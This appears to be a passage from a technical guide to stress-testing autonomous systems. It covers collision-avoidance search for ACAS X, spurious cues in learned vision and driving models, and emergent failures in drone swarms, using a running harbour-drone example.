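Large passenger aircraft carry a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed. The long-standing system is TCAS, and its successor is ACAS X. Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X before the aviation standards body RTCA accepted it in September 2018. They counted a near mid-air collision whenever two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

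The simulated aircraft had perfect sensors. Their pilots always obeyed the system's instructions, responding to the first after five seconds and to any later one after three. The search controlled the rest of their flying, and a statistical model built from US radar records estimated how likely each movement was.

In 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 simulated runs for each, the search found near collisions in 18. In 100 encounters between three aircraft, with 1,000 runs each, it found them in 25. These are not estimates of how often ACAS X fails, because the researchers started the aircraft on courses likely to bring them close together and then searched for trouble. The near collisions had several causes, often in combination:

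- **Crossing during the delay.** The system told one aircraft to climb and the other to descend, but they swapped heights before the pilots reacted. Following the instructions then brought them closer together.
- **Fast turns and descents.** One aircraft turned hard while the other descended quickly, which left too little time to separate them.
- **Moving the wrong way first.** A pilot happened to move against the instruction during the delay, then obeyed it too late.
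- **Sudden manoeuvres.** Two aircraft were about to pass safely at different heights when one accelerated vertically towards the other.
- **Conflicting messages among three aircraft.** The systems agree in pairs on who climbs and who descends. In rare cases, all three aircraft received conflicting messages, and all three got the same vertical instruction.
- **Too little room.** An aircraft caught between two others had nowhere to go.

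The three-aircraft conflict is the most important of these because better piloting would not remove it. The ACAS X developers already knew about the problem and were working on it, so it was less of a discovery. It is still good evidence for the method, since the search found a real design flaw without anyone pointing it out. The researchers considered many of the sudden manoeuvres even less likely than their model implied, because real pilots receive an earlier warning of nearby traffic, which the simulator left out.

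The researchers also compared the tree search with plain random sampling, giving both the same computing time on the same 100 two-aircraft encounters. The tree search found more near collisions with more time, while random sampling found none. The search was worth the extra complexity for failures this rare.

### Comparing two systems

Adaptive stress testing can also search for cases where one system fails and another succeeds. Lee and colleagues ran two simulators side by side with the same seeds, one containing ACAS X and the other TCAS. The reward rose when the first system failed or came close to failing, and fell when the second did. Both systems faced the same disturbances until their behaviour diverged. The harbour team could use this method after a software update to search for landings that the old version handled and the new one doesn't.

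The researchers searched 2,700 two-aircraft encounters, with 3,000 iterations for each, and kept the ten best runs from each encounter. Of these 27,000 runs, 28 runs from ten encounters had a near collision when the aircraft used ACAS X but not when they used TCAS. When the researchers reversed the roles of the two systems, 39 runs from 22 encounters had a near collision with TCAS in use but not with ACAS X.

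Comparing the number of encounters is fairer, because several of the best runs from one encounter may be slight variations of the same failure. If the two systems were equally prone to such failures and the encounters were independent, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 22 would occur about one time in 20. This alone is only moderate evidence that ACAS X is safer. But the researchers also cite separate simulations, the largest with more than 75 million encounters, in which ACAS X reduced the risk of a near collision by 17 to 54 per cent.

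The comparison was more useful for explaining how the systems differ. ACAS X gives fewer unnecessary alerts, partly because it waits longer to alert. In some encounters with fast-climbing or fast-descending aircraft, it waited too long, while TCAS acted in time. The designers could then weigh these rare failures against the reduction in unnecessary alerts.

One TCAS failure illustrates emergent behaviour. Two aircraft approached almost head-on at the same altitude, and TCAS gave its first instructions just as they crossed in altitude. Following the instructions brought the aircraft closer together, so TCAS reversed them, but the aircraft crossed again before the pilots could react. They then crossed a third time and nearly collided. The repeated crossings came from the interaction between the instructions and the pilots' delay in responding.

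Adaptive stress testing has since spread beyond aircraft. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, used it to test a ship's collision-avoidance system. Their algorithm steers several other ships towards a collision, and it keeps a memory of earlier observations because it has access to only part of the simulator's state. The trained algorithm also worked in traffic situations it had not been trained on, and the researchers could adapt it to another version of the collision-avoidance system. This could save a lot of computing when developers release frequent updates. According to *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (2026), NASA centres are exploring related methods for highly autonomous spacecraft.

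Another kind of stress test ignores how likely an input is. NREC, Carnegie Mellon University's robotics centre, built a tool that feeds a system abnormal inputs, such as impossible sensor readings or values that cause a division by zero, until it behaves unsafely. NREC's *Stress Testing for Autonomous Systems* presents the tool as a way to find software errors that field tests would probably miss. It suits bugs like the F-22's trouble at the date line, which are caused by an unusual value rather than an unlikely series of events.

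### Breaking a written requirement

Falsification is a search for conditions in which a system breaks a formally stated requirement. Engineers often write the requirement in signal temporal logic, a language for statements about measurements over time. For the harbour, they might require that any two drones always stay at least five metres apart and that each drone eventually lands.

Such a requirement gives each run a robustness score, which measures by how much the run satisfied or violated it. If two drones must stay at least five metres apart and their closest approach is seven metres, the score is 2. If their closest approach is four metres, the score is −1, and the run is a counterexample. For "always", the score is the lowest value during the run, and for "eventually", it is the highest. When engineers join two requirements with "and", the combined score is the lower of the two. The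 search tries to lower the score below zero.

Joined requirements may use different units, so engineers have to scale the measurements before comparing them. If the harbour team compares metres of separation directly with seconds of delay, the search may spend all its time on whichever requirement has the smaller numbers. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides each measurement by a typical value for this reason.

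Falsification usually searches for the most severe violation, whereas adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely one. Falsification works well for requirements that engineers can state exactly. But like other tests based on requirements, it will miss a standoff between two drones unless a requirement covers the delay this causes. RAPT's clustering is better suited to finding such behaviour, provided one of the measurements in the score tree changes when it occurs.

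### Collecting many different failures

Quality-diversity search looks for a varied collection of strong results instead of a single best one. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a simple version called MAP-Elites. Engineers choose a few features that describe a run and divide their ranges into a grid. The harbour team could use wind speed and the number of drones waiting to land. The algorithm fills some cells with random runs, then repeatedly picks a stored run, changes it slightly and simulates it again. The new run goes into the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring run.

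If a high score means a near miss or a crash, the team gets the worst run found for each combination of wind and number of waiting drones. They can then see whether the drones fail only in strong wind with a long queue, or also in calm air with two drones. The stored runs also help the search, because a small change to a harmless run from one combination may produce a serious failure in a neighbouring one.

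*Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2025) applies the idea to terrain that is difficult for legged robots, and cites a similar method for dangerous driving scenarios. The paper notes that these searches often need a lot of computing. They also provide variety only in the features engineers choose. If the harbour grid leaves out the timing of radio messages, every cell could contain the same dispute over the pad.

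### Scenarios from language models

Someone has to define what can vary in all these searches, and language models can now do some of that work. *SG-CADVLM* (2026) uses a model that reads both text and images to turn crash reports into driving scenarios that a simulator can run. These scenarios give testers realistic starting points, but they have the gaps usually found in incident reports.

Zeng and colleagues use a language model to turn a description of a dangerous situation into a formal specification. Ordinary software checks the specification and returns any errors to the model for repair. Other software then alters recorded or generated traffic to satisfy the specification, and a monitor, rather than the language model, rejects any scenario that doesn't.

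The method also tries to make each scenario fair. If one algorithm plans both an attacking car and the car under test, it may move the attacker away to keep the other car safe, or make the attacker chase that car as it tries to escape. Zeng and colleagues plan the attack first, against a car that doesn't react, and then plan a response that can use information about the attacker only after the attack has begun. If a safe response exists, a crash was avoidable and is therefore evidence about the driving software.

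The descriptions produced at least one valid scenario for 11 of the 16 pre-crash situation types that the public driving data could represent. The share of valid scenarios was 14 percentage points higher than with a comparison method tuned separately for each type. Learned driving software failed more often in these scenarios than in the original traffic, and further training on them reduced its failures in critical situations. The size of that improvement depended on the distance kept from the vehicle ahead in the example responses, not on the scenario generator, so it isn't evidence that the generated scenarios were especially good.

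Language models can also help decide what to test next. *AutonomyLens* (Agrawal, Garapati and Zhang, 2026) proposes a testing loop whose goals change as results come in. For the harbour, a model could find in the logs that drones often hesitate near gulls, and propose runs with more gulls. This might bring in factors the team forgot to list. But even a plausible suggestion is a guess until the team has tested it in the simulator.

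### How a search can mislead

A search for failures tends to concentrate its runs where the simulator is wrong. Suppose the simulated wind behind the moored ship changes direction instantly, which real wind never does. A fixed design would put a few runs there, but a search for crashes would soon put most of its runs there because the drones crash there. Adaptive stress testing gives only partial protection because it penalises unlikely disturbances but not wrong physics. The team should replay a sample of the failures in a more accurate simulator, or in live trials when that is safe. *White paper* (2026), on transferring civilian research to defence, calls for systematic comparisons of this kind to learn which simulated failures are likely to occur in operation.

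Searches also tend to return the same failure many times. Once adaptive stress testing has found a failure, it spends the rest of its effort looking for more likely versions of it. A hundred crashes may therefore have a single cause, and the number of crashes mostly reflects how long the search ran. To find different failures, the team can start from many different conditions, penalise runs that resemble known failures or use a quality-diversity search. It can also fix the fault and search again, which shows whether the first failure was hiding others. Sorting the results is a large task, because a search can produce far more output than engineers can read.

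A search that finds no failure is weak evidence that the system is safe. In the two-aircraft tests of ACAS X, 82 of the 100 searches found no near collision, and Lee and colleagues could not tell whether those encounters were safe or the search had missed one. If a team draws its runs at random from realistic conditions, a long series of successes puts an upper limit on the plausible failure rate. The runs in a search don't support that calculation in the same way, because the algorithm chose them to look for failures.

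The harbour team can at least check whether its search can find the kind of failure it fears. It could plant a fault in a copy of the flight software, such as one that makes two drones claim the pad if a message arrives between two and three seconds late in strong wind, and have someone who doesn't know about the fault run the search. If the search misses it, finding nothing in the real software is only weak evidence that no such fault exists there. If the search finds it after 50,000 runs, the team knows that 5,000 would have been too few, at least for faults of that kind.

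## Finding wrong associations in learned components

A search can show that the harbour drones miss the landing pad in some images without showing why. The camera software may have learned to recognise something that usually lay near the pad in its training images. Training adjusts the numbers inside a network until its answers match the labels on the examples, so the network can learn any cue that improves the match. *CIVIL* (2025), on robots that learn from human demonstrations, gives the example of a robot learning to pick up a coffee cup that always stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to locate the cup from the bowl's position, in which case it will succeed until someone moves the bowl.

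Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, show how such cues get into datasets assembled from separate collections. Suppose one lab films its tasks from one set of camera positions, and another lab films different tasks from different positions. The camera position has no bearing on the task, but it reveals which lab the images came from, and this narrows down the task. If each lab supplies half the data and varies tasks and positions independently, the strength of the link is

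4 / (C + 4)

Here C measures variety by summing the entropies, in bits, of tasks and of positions within each half. A link of 1 means that the position completely identifies the task. With one task and one position per lab, C is 0 and the link is 1. With four equally common tasks and four equally common positions per lab, each of the four entropies is 2 bits, so C is 8 and the link falls to a third.

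### An invented example: a detector that relies on roads

Suppose a drone's software has to find vehicles, and 95 per cent of the vehicles in its training images are on roads. It finds 98 per cent of vehicles on roads and 55 per cent of those off roads. The developers test it on other images from the same flights, so 95 per cent of the test vehicles are on roads too. The software scores

0.95 × 98 + 0.05 × 55 = 95.85 per cent

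In a balanced test, with half the vehicles off roads, it scores 76.5 per cent. The developers' test can give the worse of two detectors the higher score. A detector that finds 95 per cent of vehicles everywhere would score slightly lower than this one on the developers' images, but 18.5 percentage points higher in the balanced test.

The developers' images contain evidence of the problem. Of 400 test vehicles, about 20 would be off roads, and the software would miss about nine of them. But to find it, someone has to record which vehicles are off roads and score them separately. In a simulator, the team decides where to put each vehicle, so it can test equal numbers on and off roads.

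| Runs per cell | Chance of detecting the gap | 95% margin of error on the 43-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42% | ±32 points |
| 20 | 93% | ±23 points |
| 100 | over 99.9% | ±10 points |
| 400 | over 99.9% | ±5 points |

"Detecting" here means getting a p-value below the usual 5 per cent threshold in Fisher's exact test, which compares two proportions. Twenty runs per cell are enough to detect a gap this large, but a gap of five points, such as 98 against 93 per cent, would need about 400 per cell. Each run also needs a different scene, because 20 nearly identical pictures of one truck provide little more information than a single picture.

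### Separating the cue from the cause

The gap shows that something about off-road scenes matters, but it might not be the missing road. Vehicles stand out on pale asphalt, while a green truck on grass may be hard even for a person to see. In that case the software has a difficult task, which calls for a different repair from a wrong association. The team can tell these explanations apart with a crossed design, which varies the road and the contrast independently:

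| Scene | Vehicles found if the software relies on roads | Vehicles found if it needs strong contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Road, strong contrast | 98% | 98% |
| Road, weak contrast | 98% | 55% |
| No road, strong contrast | 55% | 98% |
| No road, weak contrast | 55% | 55% |

If the original images contained only the first and last kinds of scene, both explanations fit them equally well. The scenes in the two middle rows are rare in recordings but easy to render. The team should also render scenes with no vehicle at all. If the software reports vehicles on empty roads more often than in empty fields, the road itself is contributing to the detections.

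Researchers build similar designs from photographs. *Corner Cases* (2025) takes objects from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and places them in the centre or corner of an image, at three sizes, against their original background or a random one. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) adds a cue to images of ten kinds of object. The cue is a coloured patch, tint or background that matches the object's kind in 50, 80 or 95 per cent of the training images. One test set keeps the same match rate, and the other assigns the cue at random, so it matches only 10 per cent of the time. A network that relies on the cue will do well on the first set and badly on the second.

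Collecting data at more sites helps only if the false cue varies between them. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) points out that methods which look for predictors that hold in every environment fail when the false cue is the same in all of them. If vehicles keep to roads at every site, only a scene that deliberately places a vehicle off-road can separate the two.

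### Causal confusion in systems that learn by imitation

Many driving systems and robots learn by imitation, in which a network is trained on recordings of an expert to predict the expert's next action. These recordings can contain traces of the expert's own actions, which the network can use as cues. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that can see the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on. It then predicts the recorded braking very well, but when it drives the car itself, the light stays off until it brakes, so it has no cue to start braking.

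The researchers tested the idea on five tasks: a car climbing a hill, a hopping robot and three Atari games. In one version, the network's input included the expert's previous action, for instance as a small number on the game screen. In the other, they left it out or replaced it with noise. Both versions had almost no error on held-out recordings, but networks given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never matched them. In Pong, including the previous action improved predictions on held-out recordings but lowered the score in actual play.

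Earlier driving experiments cited by de Haan and colleagues followed the same pattern. A network that received the car's recent path predicted the driving in held-out recordings better than one that didn't. When it drove, it covered little more than half the distance the other network did and averaged 6.5 collisions to the other's 3.4, though the collision counts varied widely. A team that used held-out recordings to choose between the two would have picked the network that drove worse.

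Their remedy is close to a crossed design. They trained one network to work with any subset of its inputs switched off, then ran it with different subsets of inputs and kept the subset that earned the highest reward. On the hill and hopping tasks, this took only tens of runs. It worked less well when each input mixed the cause with the cue, so for the games they first had to train another network to split the image into separate features.

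*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) found a similar fault in a more realistic setting, the driving simulator CARLA. The network received a camera image and the car's speed. In the training recordings, a stationary car, such as one at a red light, nearly always stays stationary for the next moment. The network learned to link low speed with not accelerating, and some cars stopped and never restarted. The researchers named this the inertia problem, and counted it when a car ran out of time after standing still for at least eight seconds without using the throttle.

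The share of runs that failed this way rose with the amount of training data, and in most conditions the best-performing networks had been trained on only 10 of the 100 hours of driving available. The researchers then also trained the network to estimate the car's speed from the image, so that it would rely less on the speed input. Some cars still froze, but success rose from 66 to 90 per cent in an unfamiliar town with new weather and no traffic, and from 13 to 24 per cent in dense traffic.

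In a simple crossed test for this fault, the team starts the car at rest and at walking pace, in front of both red and green lights, and checks whether the starting speed or the light's colour determines if it drives on.

Later work has mostly dealt with one symptom at a time. *TransFuser* (2022) added a hand-written rule that makes a car creep forward for 1.5 seconds if it hasn't moved for 55 seconds, unless its laser scanner detects something ahead. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) almost eliminated time-outs by explicitly training the network to decide between stopping and going, but a few cars still froze at traffic lights. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addressed networks that repeat their previous action. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (2023) found networks steering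 straight at the next point on the route, which can cause catastrophic steering errors when that point is far away.

*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong et al., November 2026) still described the whole family as unsolved, because each case had needed its own fix and nobody had shown that an easy fix for one works for another. The paper also mentioned a rival explanation, covariate shift, in which a system's own actions lead it into situations that its training data never covered. Testers don't need to know which explanation is right, because under either one the fault appears only in closed-loop tests, and scoring predictions on recordings will miss it.

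### Tools that render controlled scenes

Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) built *3DB*, a tool for running such experiments on vision software. A user supplies three-dimensional models of objects and a set of surroundings, then chooses what to vary, such as the camera angle, the background or the object's surface. The tool renders the combinations, runs the vision software on each image and shows where the software fails.

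The researchers applied it to ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. When they gave objects the skin of an animal, such as a zebra or a crocodile, accuracy fell by 90 to 95 per cent on images that the classifier had previously got right. It usually named something that matched the skin better than the shape. They also placed a coffee mug in 408 surroundings. The classifier did best against skies, fields and mountains, probably because these are less cluttered. If it had depended on familiar settings, it should have done best indoors. The distinction between familiar settings and clutter is the same as the one between roads and contrast in the detector example.

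Another experiment with the mug began without a suspected cue. A map of accuracy over the mug's surface showed that the classifier did worse when the inside was visible. The researchers noticed that mugs in the training photographs usually contained coffee, so they rendered the mug with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee. The classifier gave the same answer for all the mixtures in only 20.7 per cent of the camera views. One person went from the suspicion to the result in less than a day.

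In *MAPS*, Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to 2,618 object models and nine factors covering the camera, lighting and background. They tested 20 classifiers on objects from 100 categories, rendering each object 5,000 times with factor values chosen by Latin hypercube sampling. They then fitted a regression to estimate how much each factor changed the classifier's margin, which is the correct category's score minus the highest score among the wrong categories.

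Camera distance and height caused the most trouble for all the classifiers, partly because a distant object fills fewer pixels. The differences between classifiers are more informative. ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet were about equally accurate but differed markedly in their sensitivity to light brightness and background colour intensity, which a team comparing only their accuracy would miss.

### Recent robot and driving models

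Xing and colleagues tested π0, a general-purpose robot model that takes camera images and written instructions. They trained it further on two tasks, each filmed from its own camera position, and then swapped the positions. A real robot arm running the model often carried out the task that belonged to the camera position instead of the one in the instruction. The arm succeeded in only 20 per cent of the swapped trials.

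Adding a third task, filmed from both positions, raised success to 75 per cent and removed the wrong behaviour. Weakening the link between position and task was enough, as the researchers never added the swapped combinations. In a simulated experiment with another model, they increased the number of camera positions from two to ten but tied each position to one task. Success on unfamiliar combinations fell to zero, so variety in the data helped only when the factors varied independently.

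In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested six released driving models by editing real camera frames. They made one copy of each frame without the pedestrian and another darkened to resemble night, then compared the paths that each model planned. In 787 cases, the path planned without the pedestrian would have come within a metre of the pedestrian's future position. Restoring the pedestrian produced avoidance in only 15 of these cases, or 1.9 per cent. To count as avoidance, the path had to shift by at least half a metre on average and add at least half a metre of clearance.

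Darkening the image moved every model's path further than removing the pedestrian did. A careful driver slows down at night, but three of the models planned to go faster in the darkened scene, one by 37 per cent. Fourteen frames were enough to show for every model that lighting had the larger effect. Judging whether a model responded to danger at all generally required far more, over 1,000 in some cases by the researchers' estimate.

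These results are worrying, but they don't show that the cars would hit people. The researchers compared only the first 2.5 seconds of each planned path, and the models never drove, so the test could not show whether they would have braked later. In most of the 787 cases, the researchers paired a frame from a slow or stationary car with an input speed of 4 or 8 metres per second, which may have conflicted with the image. There were only 53 cases at the recorded speeds, with one avoidance, which is also 1.9 per cent but from a very small sample.

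### Objections to controlled scenes

A crossed design separates only the cues that somebody thought to vary, which is a serious limit when the cues are unknown. Xing and colleagues showed that robot models take shortcuts, but could not identify which cues the models had picked up from a dataset of more than a million recordings. A team can list suspect cues by checking how well each recorded property of the training images, such as site, date or camera, predicts the label. It can also remove the cause and leave everything else unchanged, as Yang and colleagues did with the pedestrian. If the software still reports a vehicle after the team deletes it, something else in the scene is producing the answer, and the test shows this even if the team doesn't know what the cue is.

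Rendering and editing can also introduce misleading cues. A simulated truck may have a sharp shadow on asphalt and none on grass, and software that relies on the shadow will then seem to rely on the road. *Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?* (2026) matches the size of its edits across different kinds of change to reduce such cues, but warns that its checks "do not prove that every shortcut has been removed". Sham edits give some idea of how large the problem is. Yang and colleagues pasted patches from their editing software onto empty road, and these moved the planned paths by 5 to 17 per cent as much as removing a pedestrian did, so their main result is unlikely to be an editing artefact.

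Teams can also keep the real object and change only its surroundings. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) uses an image generator to put four new backgrounds behind each photographed object, for instance placing birds in front of water and land. The object doesn't look artificial, but its lighting may no longer match the scene.

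Software may also fail in simulation because the graphics are unfamiliar, which is one form of the reality gap. A crossed design partly checks for this, because the same simulator renders every cell. If the detector finds 98 per cent of rendered vehicles on roads, unfamiliar-looking vehicles can't explain why it finds only 55 per cent elsewhere, though badly rendered grass still could. Galella and colleagues searched for settings in which at least one of three classifiers recognised each object, and eventually found them for all 2,618 objects. This rules out unusable object models, but it is a weak test because an object needed only one recognised picture to pass.

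The coffee experiment is weaker on this point. ResNet-18 recognised the rendered mug only 13.4 per cent of the time even in an easy pose on a white background, against 42 per cent for real photographs of mugs, so its sensitivity to the liquid may partly reflect already unstable predictions. To check other results against reality, Leclerc and colleagues chose five successes and five failures for each of several objects, recreated the scenes in a real room and photographed them. The classifier was either right on both the photograph and the render or wrong on both 85 per cent of the time.

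### Looking inside the network

Testers with access to the network can also examine its internal states. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) has a section on visibility into learned models, and the department's guidebook on autonomous systems lists "cognitive instrumentation" (recording a system's internal processing during a test) among its methods.

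One technique is a probe, a simple statistical model that predicts a property of the scene from the network's internal activity. The harbour team could record this activity for rendered scenes with and without a road, then test whether a probe can distinguish the two. Probes trained on ordinary photographs can learn the same kind of wrong association they are meant to find, as Galella and colleagues note, because the roads in those photographs appear alongside other things. Rendered scenes avoid much of this problem because the team sets each factor.

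A successful probe shows that the network contains information about the road, but not that the detector uses it. To test whether it does, the team can alter the road signal inside the network while leaving the image unchanged. If the software then stops reporting a vehicle it had found, the signal matters. The team can repeat this on real photographs, which removes the objection about graphics. Altering one signal may disturb others, though, so the team should compare the effect with that of random changes of the same size.

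Heatmaps that highlight the parts of an image behind an answer are easier to produce, but Leclerc and colleagues cite research showing that such explanations can be fragile or misleading. Written explanations need similar caution. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) finds it unclear whether driving models built on language models do better because they reason about causes or because they exploit shortcuts in the language. If a model writes "slowing for the pedestrian", testers should still run the same scene without the pedestrian to check whether it slows anyway.

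## Finding behaviour that arises between systems

Controlled scenes can show that each of the four harbour drones recognises the landing pad for the right reasons. All four can still fail to land, because each drone's flight also depends on what the other three do.

### Four drones that cannot agree

Suppose the drones share the pad by a simple rule. A drone that is ready to land broadcasts a claim and waits six seconds. If it receives no other claim, it descends, and the others hold off until the pad is free. If another claim arrives, the drone withdraws its own and tries again ten seconds later. One drone on its own lands every time. But suppose two drones arrive almost together, and messages take half a second:

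1. Drone A claims the pad at 0 seconds. Drone B claims it at 0.3 seconds, before A's message has arrived.
2. B receives A's claim at 0.5 seconds and withdraws. A receives B's claim at 0.8 seconds and withdraws too.
3. Ten seconds later they try again, B at 10.5 seconds and A at 10.8. The gap is still 0.3 seconds, so the claims cross again.
4. This repeats until a battery runs low, while the other two drones hold off for a pad that stays empty.

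Programmers call this livelock: the systems keep acting but make no progress. The cause here is synchronisation, because the identical ten-second waits keep the drones in step. The usual remedy is a random wait, say between 0 and 10 seconds. If n drones are waiting and messages take d seconds, the first claim succeeds only if no other drone makes one within the next d seconds. For two or more drones, the chance of that is

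(1 − d/10)^n

Each successful claim leaves one drone fewer. If all the drones arrive together, the average number of failed rounds before the last one lands is:

| Drones | Messages take 0.5 seconds | 2 seconds | 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 25 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 16.6 | 501 |
| 16 | 9.4 | 156 | 131,053 |

Suppose a failed round takes 15 seconds and every drone has five minutes of spare charge, enough for 20 failed rounds. With a two-second delay, eight drones go through about 17 failed rounds on average, but nine go through 23. A team that tested only four drones would see them lose about 44 seconds and have little reason to worry, even though sixteen drones would lose 39 minutes.

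Many interaction effects have a threshold like this. Going from four drones to sixteen raises the number of pairs that can interfere with each other from 6 to 120, but each drone's spare charge and the capacity of the radio channel stay the same. Below the threshold, there is enough spare charge and channel capacity to hide the interference.

### Other ways that sound systems fail together

A feedback loop can make the harbour problem worse. Every failed round adds messages to the radio channel, a crowded channel delays messages, and delayed messages cause more rounds to fail. The repeated crossings of the two aircraft using TCAS also came from a feedback loop.

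In a deadlock, each system waits for something that another one holds. A drone on the pad might need a clear departure lane before it takes off, while the next drone hovers in that lane waiting for the pad. Competition for a shared resource can also harm the group without causing a deadlock. If every drone claims the pad early to protect its own reserve, one with 40 per cent charge may land ahead of one with 10 per cent.

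When systems imitate each other, one system's mistake can spread to the rest. If each drone treats a neighbour's aborted landing as evidence of strong wind, a single faulty reading could send all four to the reserve site even in calm air.

### What a campaign has to vary

Simulations should include more systems than the owner plans to field, since fleets grow. They should also mix software versions, because a real fleet is mixed for as long as an update takes. If an update shortens the wait after a crossed claim from ten seconds to five, drones with the new software will nearly always claim the pad first, and an old one may wait until its battery is low. Tests of all-old and all-new fleets would miss this. With four drones there are only five mixes to try, from no updated drones to four.

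Identical systems carry a different risk. In *Never feed it after midnight*, Moylan (2020) points out that human drivers react differently to the same conditions, which limits the effect of any one bad reaction, whereas automated cars with the same software all react the same way. Moylan notes in *Testing for emergent behaviours in complex systems* that public roads will also carry many makes and models.

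The campaign should also test message delays longer than the drones' six-second wait, but the harbour team's original list stopped at five seconds. If messages take seven seconds to arrive, two drones can each wait six seconds, receive nothing and descend onto the same pad, causing a collision instead of a standoff.

Finally, the runs have to be long enough for the systems to finish interacting. If a simulation of sixteen drones stops after five minutes, some will still be negotiating, and a poorly designed scoring rule will record only that nothing crashed.

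### Listing every short sequence of events

Some interaction faults depend only on the order of events, and a computer can list every order of a short sequence. In one round between two drones, each sends a claim and receives the other's. Four events can be arranged in 24 orders, but only six are possible here because each claim must be sent before it is received. In two of the six, one drone receives a claim before making its own and holds off. In the other four, both drones send their claims before receiving the other's.

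Engineers can use Monterey Phoenix, a modelling tool developed at the US Naval Postgraduate School, to look for unwanted behaviour across a whole mission. *UAV Swarm Behavior Modeling for Early Exposure of Failure Modes* (Revill, 2016) explains the method. Engineers describe separately what each participant might do, including the people and the surroundings, and then add rules that link them, such as that a drone starts its mission only after the operator's command. The tool lists every sequence of events that obeys the rules, up to a limit on repetition called the scope. People or automated checks then look through the sequences for anything unwanted. In one model from a talk, *Practical Modeling Concepts for Engineering Emergence in Systems of Systems* (Giammarco, 2018), adding the linking rules reduced the number of sequences at scope 3 from 224 to six.

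The number of sequences can grow exponentially with the scope, so analysts usually stop at a scope of about 3. They rely on the small scope hypothesis, which holds that most flaws in a model appear in small examples. Revill cites a check of one architecture model in which every behaviour seen at scope 20 had already appeared at scope 3.

Revill modelled a rescue mission with seven kinds of failure. In some sequences, a drone with just enough fuel to get home left right after finding a possible survivor. The low-fuel rule that caused this was sensible, but leaving was a poor choice when a life was at stake. Revill added two alternatives. The operator could let the drone keep tracking the person and lose the aircraft, or another drone could take over. *Acquisition Decision Support with Monterey Phoenix* (Giammarco, 2022) describes a rescue model built for a competition, in which two sequences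 revealed three rule violations that nobody had expected.

These are useful findings for a method that needs no flight software or physics. But the tool can only rearrange events that somebody wrote down, and it does not show how often each sequence it lists occurs or how much charge it uses. Revill also left communication between drones for later work, so the low-fuel result concerns the mission's priorities more than any interaction within the swarm. Revill recommended modelling each failure separately because the sequences were too hard to inspect with all the failures in one model, but this removes any interaction between failures.

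### Disturbing a swarm until it fails

Fuzzing means running a program on many altered inputs to see what breaks it. For ordinary software, a fuzzing tool usually keeps the inputs that reach new lines of code. *SWARMFLAWFINDER* (Jung, Ahad and colleagues) explains that this fails for drone swarms because their software runs the same loop over and over, so a few tests reach most of the code but cover very little of the behaviour.

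The tool adds an extra drone that flies near the swarm without touching it. After each test, it works out how much each object influenced each drone by removing the objects one at a time and calculating how far the drone's path would have changed. If the pattern of influences resembles an earlier test, the tool changes the next test a lot, but if the pattern is new, it makes only a slight change to explore nearby behaviour.

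Jung and colleagues tried this on four published swarm algorithms and found 42 flaws, all of which the developers acknowledged. In one algorithm, each drone adds up several simulated forces, including a pull towards the swarm and a push away from obstacles. The pull grows with distance, so a drone that falls far behind flies straight at a wall to rejoin the others. In another, the drones bid for tasks, but a crashed drone can still win a bid, which leaves the swarm waiting for it forever. Each repair worked on its own, but two of the repairs to the first algorithm conflicted when combined, and the researchers had to retune the settings by hand.

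Removing objects one by one takes a lot of computing. In *RSFuzz*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) calculate that one test with 15 drones and four other objects, over 1,400 time steps, needs 26,600 extra calculations. Their newer method gives the swarm a robustness score for keeping its distance, speed and progress within limits. The method picks the drone with the most influence on its neighbours and places the intruder where the score falls furthest.

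With four drones running the first algorithm, the older tool made 1,521 of 2,000 missions fail, the new tool 1,803, and random placement 278. A variant made 1,947 fail, but it lets intruders jump instantly to new positions, which no real drone can do. Without an intruder, one mission in 50 failed, so these flaws matter mainly when something approaches the swarm, such as the gulls or the stranger's drone on the harbour team's list.

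Zhou and colleagues also varied the size of the swarm, and found that its effect depended on the algorithm. With the first algorithm, collisions between drones in the swarm made up 10 per cent of the failures with four drones, 34 per cent with six and 68 per cent with eight. With more neighbours to avoid, the drones more often faced conflicting forces. With another algorithm, the share followed no steady trend. It was 76 per cent with six drones, 56 per cent with eight and 68 per cent with ten.

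Other tools falsify data instead of adding a drone. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) describes tests that shift one drone's GPS reading by five or ten metres in swarms of 5, 10 and 15 drones. The attacks' success rate ranged from 28 to 100 per cent, and in most settings larger swarms failed after less time with false readings. *Automated Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Multi-Robot Navigation Systems* reports five design flaws in two collision-avoidance methods, where a single false message could cause a collision.

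### Rewarding whatever is new

Novelty search drops the idea of failure altogether and looks for runs unlike any before. Engineers describe each run with a few measurements, and the search scores it by

novelty = average distance to its k most similar earlier runs

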